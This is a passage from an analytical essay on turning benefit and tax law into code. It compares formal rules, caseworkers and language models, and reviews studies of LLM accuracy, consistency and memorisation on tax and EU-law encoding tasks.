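Before-and-after comparisons have a similar weakness. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) describes Bradley Ledgerwood, a disabled man in Arkansas whose paid care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 when the state switched from a nurse's assessment to an algorithmic tool. He feared he would have to move into a nursing home. His condition had not changed, so the two methods disagreed, but deciding which was wrong requires an independent standard for how much care he should have received.

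A better study would give the same real applications to caseworkers and to the program. Independent lawyers who had seen neither set of results would work out the correct answers. Where the law allows several answers, they would record all of them. The researchers could then count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately, and record how much money each person lost and for how long. They would also need to follow cases through appeal, because an error corrected in a week does less harm than one that lasts two years. The comparison should also include the cost of maintaining the program and the time people spent waiting for caseworkers' decisions.

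The sample would have to contain enough unusual cases. If one applicant in 200 is a grandmother raising her grandchild, a random sample of 400 will include about two, and the program could refuse both without much effect on its overall score. Researchers would need to seek out perhaps 100 such applicants and report the program's results for them separately.

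## Dividing the work between formal rules, language models and people

An agency can divide a case between a program and a caseworker. When a grandmother applies on behalf of her grandchild, a program could add up the household's income while the caseworker decides whether she is the one raising the child. Language models can also draft a formal encoding of a rule or apply the rule's text without one.

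### Laws that leave little to decide

One way to divide the work is to encode only the laws that suit formal rules. In *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, Surden (2011) argues that some areas of law are far more predictable than others, so it makes little sense to ask whether law as a whole is predictable enough for computers. Uncertainty arises wherever officials have a choice, for instance about which laws govern a case or how to apply them. Where they have few such choices, a computer can often reach the same result they would.

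Surden's main example is personal income tax in the United States. Officials usually work out what someone owes from a known set of statutes, regulations and interpretations, and the Internal Revenue Service routinely accepts returns that people prepare with software. By contrast, he finds it hard to imagine a computer satisfactorily deciding most disputes about free speech under the US Constitution.

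On this account, a clear text isn't enough to make a law predictable. Tax officials could in theory challenge people for relying on the published rules, and if they did this routinely, the same statute would be much harder to encode. Surden thinks the predictable areas are probably a fairly small share of the law, although there are still many of them. They mostly concern routine compliance by ordinary people.

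Predicting a result is also different from deriving it. Surden cites a study in which a statistical model correctly predicted 75% of US Supreme Court decisions, while legal experts predicted 59%. But a losing party would not accept the model's forecast as the reason for the decision.

Many governments follow a policy like the one Surden's thesis suggests. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) attributes a similar view to Australian commentators, who think that only prescriptive rules are easy to encode and that people should decide wherever a law calls for judgement.

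But choosing a predictable law doesn't ensure that a team will encode it correctly. Most of the bankruptcy tools mishandled combinations of debts, although the law on that point was clear. Escher and colleagues found that some of the computer scientists thought the statute already had the structure of a program, and many believed repeating its wording would prevent distortion. One said the team didn't really need to understand the reasoning behind the statute. Predictability helps mainly with testing, because a team can compare the program's results with answers that lawyers agree on.

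### One open term in a benefit rule

Many laws combine fixed conditions with a term that needs judgement. Take an invented rule under which a claimant who leaves a job of at least 30 hours a week without good cause receives no benefit for eight weeks. Let L stand for "the claimant left the job", H for "the job was at least 30 hours a week", G for "there was good cause" and W for "the agency withholds the benefit". The encoding is

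W ↔ (L ∧ H ∧ ¬G)

where ↔ means "if and only if". A program can take L and H from the employer's records, but an official has to set G. This doesn't mean that every case needs an official. The program can calculate W once with G true and once with G false, and refer the case only if the results differ.

| Claimant | L | H | W if G is true | W if G is false | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
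| Dana left a 38-hour warehouse job | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refers the case to an official |
| Eli left a 20-hour shop job | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pays the benefit |
| Fay lost a 40-hour job when her employer closed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Pays the benefit |

Suppose Dana left her job because the only night bus to the warehouse stopped running. An official reads her letter, decides whether this was good cause, and enters the answer with reasons. The program then calculates the dates and payments. If the benefit is $150 a week, $1,200 depends on the official's answer. If Dana appeals, the tribunal can separate the official's judgement from the program's calculations.

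Under negation as failure, a blank entry for G while Dana waits for a decision would count as no good cause, so she could lose her benefit because of a backlog. The program therefore needs a separate value for "not yet decided", and the rules should specify whether payments continue in the meantime.

Guessing which terms are open is a harder problem for the coder. "Left the job" looks like a plain fact until someone resigns because her manager has told her to go quietly or be sacked. The employer's records would set L to true, although a lawyer might argue that she was dismissed. Officials therefore need the authority to change any atom, including those the coder thought were settled. They may also disagree about the night bus, so the agency would need guidance or a practice of following its own earlier decisions.

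### Language models as coders

Someone still has to encode the fixed part, which can be expensive. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reports that Direct File, the IRS's system for filing tax returns, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. Language models can draft code much faster than people, so researchers have tested whether the models can do the encoding.

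The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* summarises four experiments that a team at Georgetown University ran on US benefits rules between June 2024 and February 2025. The rules covered food stamps (SNAP) and Medicaid in California, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas, food stamps alone in Alaska, and Medicaid alone in Oklahoma. The team tested GPT-4o in all four experiments, and also tested the web versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Gemini (1.5 Flash) in the first.

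| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Answer questions about who is eligible | The models did better on one condition at a time than on all the conditions together |
| Summarise the rules from official documents | GPT-4o was generally accurate, but it often left out needed information or included irrelevant material |
| Fill in a template of rules for each state | Without the documents, GPT-4o got 0% of income and asset limits right and 100% of citizenship and work requirements. The documents improved its accuracy |
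| Write software that determines eligibility | A simple prompt produced unusable code. Detailed instructions worked best, but the output was only partly correct. Building the code in stages produced code that did not run |

The results for the template probably reflect what GPT-4o had learned in training. Citizenship and work requirements tend to be similar across states, so general knowledge was enough. Income and asset limits vary by state and year, so the model needed the current documents for those.

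These models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The Georgetown team's advice to supply the official text, instead of relying on a model's memory, has stayed more relevant. So has the team's finding that GPT-4o needed a template of rules that people had prepared, because its results otherwise varied with small changes in the prompt.

### Tax bills with and without a formal step

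More recent studies have compared two ways of using a model to calculate tax. The model can work out the answer directly, or it can translate the problem into a formal language and leave the calculation to a program.

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, used 100 cases from SARA, a collection of invented cases based on nine sections of the US tax code. SARA's creators edited those sections to remove ambiguity and encoded them by hand in Prolog. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, also used SARA, with newer models. Han and colleagues used more realistic tax returns written by accountants.

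| Study | Model | Who encoded the rules | Correct without a formal step | Correct with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurayj and colleagues | o3 | The model | 56% | 75% |
| Jurayj and colleagues | GPT-5 | The model | 76% | 53% |
| Jurayj and colleagues | GPT-5 | People | 76% | 86% |
| Kordjamshidi and colleagues | GPT-4o | People | 10% | 82% |
| Kordjamshidi and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | People | 81% | 87.5% |
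| Han and colleagues | GPT-6 | The model | 38%, or 66% with web search | 95%, or 100% after repairs |
| Han and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | The model | 40%, or 64% with web search | 52.5%, or 85% to 95% after repairs |

GPT-5 scored worse with its own Prolog because 34 of its 100 programs gave no usable answer within ten seconds. But its wrong answers fell from 24 to 13, and a wrong tax return can cost more than no return. Jurayj and colleagues estimated the cost by adding up overpaid tax, a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and $270 for each case the system would have to pass to a professional. The average cost per case was $299 when GPT-5 answered directly, $123 when it wrote its own Prolog, and $16 when it had the human encoding and five similar cases that people had already translated. The margin of error on the $299 is $288, so the size of the saving is very uncertain.

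The formal step can also reduce accuracy. On SARA's yes-or-no questions, Gemini 3 Pro was right 95% of the time when it answered directly and 87% when it used Prolog. Many of these questions, such as whether someone counts as a dependant, involve no calculation. For those, translating the facts into Prolog adds a chance of error without saving the model any arithmetic.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues suspected that some models remembered the SARA cases, which have been public since 2020. They tested this by asking models to pick the original wording of a case from among paraphrases. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 90%, after an adjustment for guessing. They then changed the figures in both the rules and the cases. On yes-or-no questions that need calculation, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 73% when it answered directly, but stayed at 95% when it only translated the facts and Prolog applied the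 rules.

Memory may not explain the whole fall, because the wrong amounts in the new questions were within about 5% of the right ones, which made them hard to reject. The scoring also favours Prolog in one respect, because the researchers got the right answers by running the human encoding. If that encoding was wrong about the statute, a system that used it would make the same mistake and still score full marks.

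Han and colleagues tried an approach closer to ordinary software development. A model wrote a separate function for each cell of a tax form, and the researchers ran the functions on worked returns. When a function gave the wrong value, the model rewrote it. The researchers then tested the finished program on returns they had not used to correct it.

The gains are impressive, but the comparison is rough. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 50 returns without the formal step and 40 with it, and only the repaired programs benefited from worked examples. Tax forms are also unusually easy to encode, because the IRS has already turned the statutes into numbered steps for ordinary taxpayers. Even so, one mistake can affect many returns. In one test on 2024 returns, GPT-5.5 got 91% of the cells right but only 35% of the returns, largely because its function for calculating refunds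 was wrong and caused an error in every return with a refund.

### Why a solver misses a misreading

A solver searches for values that make a set of formulas true. It can find contradictions in an encoding and determine whether two encodings ever give different results. But it can't compare an encoding with the statute, because the statute isn't a formula. The fact that the code runs is also weak evidence that it matches the statute. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which 88.8% of GPT-4.1's Catala code for French tax law was syntactically valid, which means only that it followed the programming language's grammar.

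Most misreadings are consistent. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from the EU directive on unfair contract terms, which protects consumers against terms they have not individually negotiated. Maria joins a gym, and the manager makes up a clause on the spot that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. She cannot change it, and he cannot prove that she negotiated it.

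Let D stand for "the business drafted the term in advance" and B for "the business cannot prove negotiation". In simplified form, Kimi K2.5 encoded "not individually negotiated" as D ∧ B, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 used D ∨ B. A solver would accept either formula. Under D ∧ B, though, Maria has no protection, because nobody drafted the clause in advance. Vernie and Grabmair consider this a mistake, since the rule about proof is meant to help consumers, not to give them another condition to meet.

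To compare encodings with each other, the researchers had nine language models each encode ten provisions of EU law. A language model, in a separate run, matched the parts that meant the same thing, and a solver listed the smallest combinations of facts on which two encodings disagreed. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common for a useful comparison, only about half always gave the same result. Pairs with more similar structures did not disagree on noticeably fewer cases.

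Some disagreements reflected real uncertainty in the law. The EU's AI Act bans certain systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, but has an exception that mentions law enforcement. In one test case, a company sells such a system to police forces. Four models' encodings classified it as banned and four as allowed, depending on whether they applied the exception to all police use or only to lawfully acquired data. The European Commission and civil society groups have also disagreed about how to interpret the exception. A solver can't settle the question, but it can give a lawyer one specific case to decide, which is much easier than reviewing eight sets of formulas.

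The method can't reveal a mistake that every encoding shares. GLM-5.1 got Maria's case right, but, like Kimi K2.5, it counted a term as not negotiated only if it was drafted in advance. The directive gives advance drafting only as the standard case, and a term can qualify in other ways. Models that have learned from similar texts may well share many such errors, so agreement among nine of them is weaker evidence than agreement among nine lawyers who worked separately.

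Human encodings contain mistakes too. Han and colleagues compared 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with a human-written version. An AI coding tool constructed proofs that 43 were equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven gave different results. The model was wrong in six of those cases. In the seventh, the human version gave certain widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 when the official instructions specified $200,000. The comparison revealed the difference, but someone had to read the instructions to see which version was right.

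### Leaving the norm in ordinary language

A developer can also leave a norm in ordinary language and have a language model apply it to each case, as the main AI companies do with the norms for their own models. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules. It accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder to manipulate, but argues that they often fail in situations nobody anticipated. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone create biological weapons that could cause mass casualties. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024 and revised since, combines rules that users can't override with defaults that they can, and tells the model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording.

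Developers use these documents to train models or to judge how models behave, but no computer executes them line by line like a program. Even an absolute prohibition in the text doesn't guarantee that a model will comply.

The advantage of a language model is that it can use context that an encoding would leave out. Suppose the home-care robot has the instruction "Respect what people tell you in confidence, unless someone's health is at serious risk." The father's illness turns out to be hereditary, and his daughter mentions that she has similar symptoms. The formula 3 − 2w has no term for heredity. A language model could connect the two facts, identify this as the kind of risk the exception is for, and first encourage the father to tell her himself. No coder would have had to foresee the case or list that third option. If no list of exceptions can be complete, as some particularists believe,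 better encodings will not remove this advantage.

The tax cases give a rough idea of how consistently models apply written norms. Jurayj and colleagues had each model calculate the tax twice from the same statutes and facts. GPT-5's two answers differed in 18 of the 100 cases, and o3's in 42. In another 17 cases, o3 gave the same wrong answer twice, so comparing two answers doesn't reveal every error. Newer models may be more consistent, but "serious risk" leaves more room for variation than these tax cases, which each have a single right answer.

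Adding logic doesn't guarantee repeatable results. When GPT-5 wrote two complete Prolog programs for each case, both ran and agreed in only 36 cases. When it translated only the facts and used the human encoding of the statutes with worked examples, both ran and agreed in 90. Most of the gain seems to come from encoding the rules once and keeping them fixed. An agency that had a model write a new encoding for every claimant would lose much of the consistency that makes encoding attractive.

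A model may also apply the wrong rule. Courts often have to use the law that was in force when the events took place. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites a test on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from around the introduction of the country's Civil Code, in which nine models showed a strong bias towards the newer law.

Finally, leaving the norm in words gives up proof and a derivation that people can inspect. Researchers could prove that Ethan always follows its policy when choosing among the plans it receives, but nobody can offer a comparable proof that a language model will always keep a confidence. When Prolog calculates a tax bill, the rules it lists are the ones that produced the result. A language model can write out its reasoning too, but Jurayj and colleagues warn that this text is less reliably connected to the answer and can seriously mislead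 readers. The robot might give the daughter a sensible explanation for its silence that had little to do with why it kept quiet.

### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Precision | Unforeseen cases | Ways to check it | Who decides open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials apply the text | Varies between officials | Good, if officials have discretion | Written reasons and appeals | The official |
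| A program applies a complete encoding | Exact and repeatable, even when wrong | Poor, because the program applies its usual rule | Tests, proofs and a list of the rules used | The coder, in advance |
| A program refers open terms to an official | Exact apart from the official's answers | Good for the open terms, and for others if officials can change any entry | Tests and proofs for the program, written reasons for the official's answers | The official, once the coder has identified the open terms |
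| A language model drafts an encoding, people approve it and a program runs it | Exact and repeatable once the encoding is fixed | Poor | As for any complete encoding, plus comparison with other drafts | Whoever approves the draft, perhaps without noticing the choice |
| A language model applies the text | Varies between attempts | Often good, but without any guarantee | Repeated trials and review of individual answers | The model, under its developer's guidance |

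For a high-volume benefit with a few vague terms, referring those terms to an official looks like the best of the five. It keeps the calculations exact and leaves the judgement to someone who can listen to the claimant and answer for the decision. Its main drawback is the time it takes officials. An agency might save that time by having a language model set G, but then Dana's $1,200 could depend on which of two attempts the agency happened to use.

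A language model could help in less risky ways, such as drafting the encoding of the eight-week rule for lawyers to test, inventing unusual claimants for those tests, or finding the relevant passages in a long letter. A formal reasoner that can veto a neural network's proposals, as in LogiKEy, can apply only what someone has encoded, so it works better for firm prohibitions than for terms like "good cause".

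Any combination can fail where one part passes information to another. If a model summarises Dana's letter as "transport problems" and leaves out that the night bus was the only one, the official may decide that she had no good cause. The program will then apply the rule correctly to a wrong answer and withhold eight weeks' benefit. The official should therefore read the letter as well as the summary, and the agency should keep both so that a tribunal can compare them.
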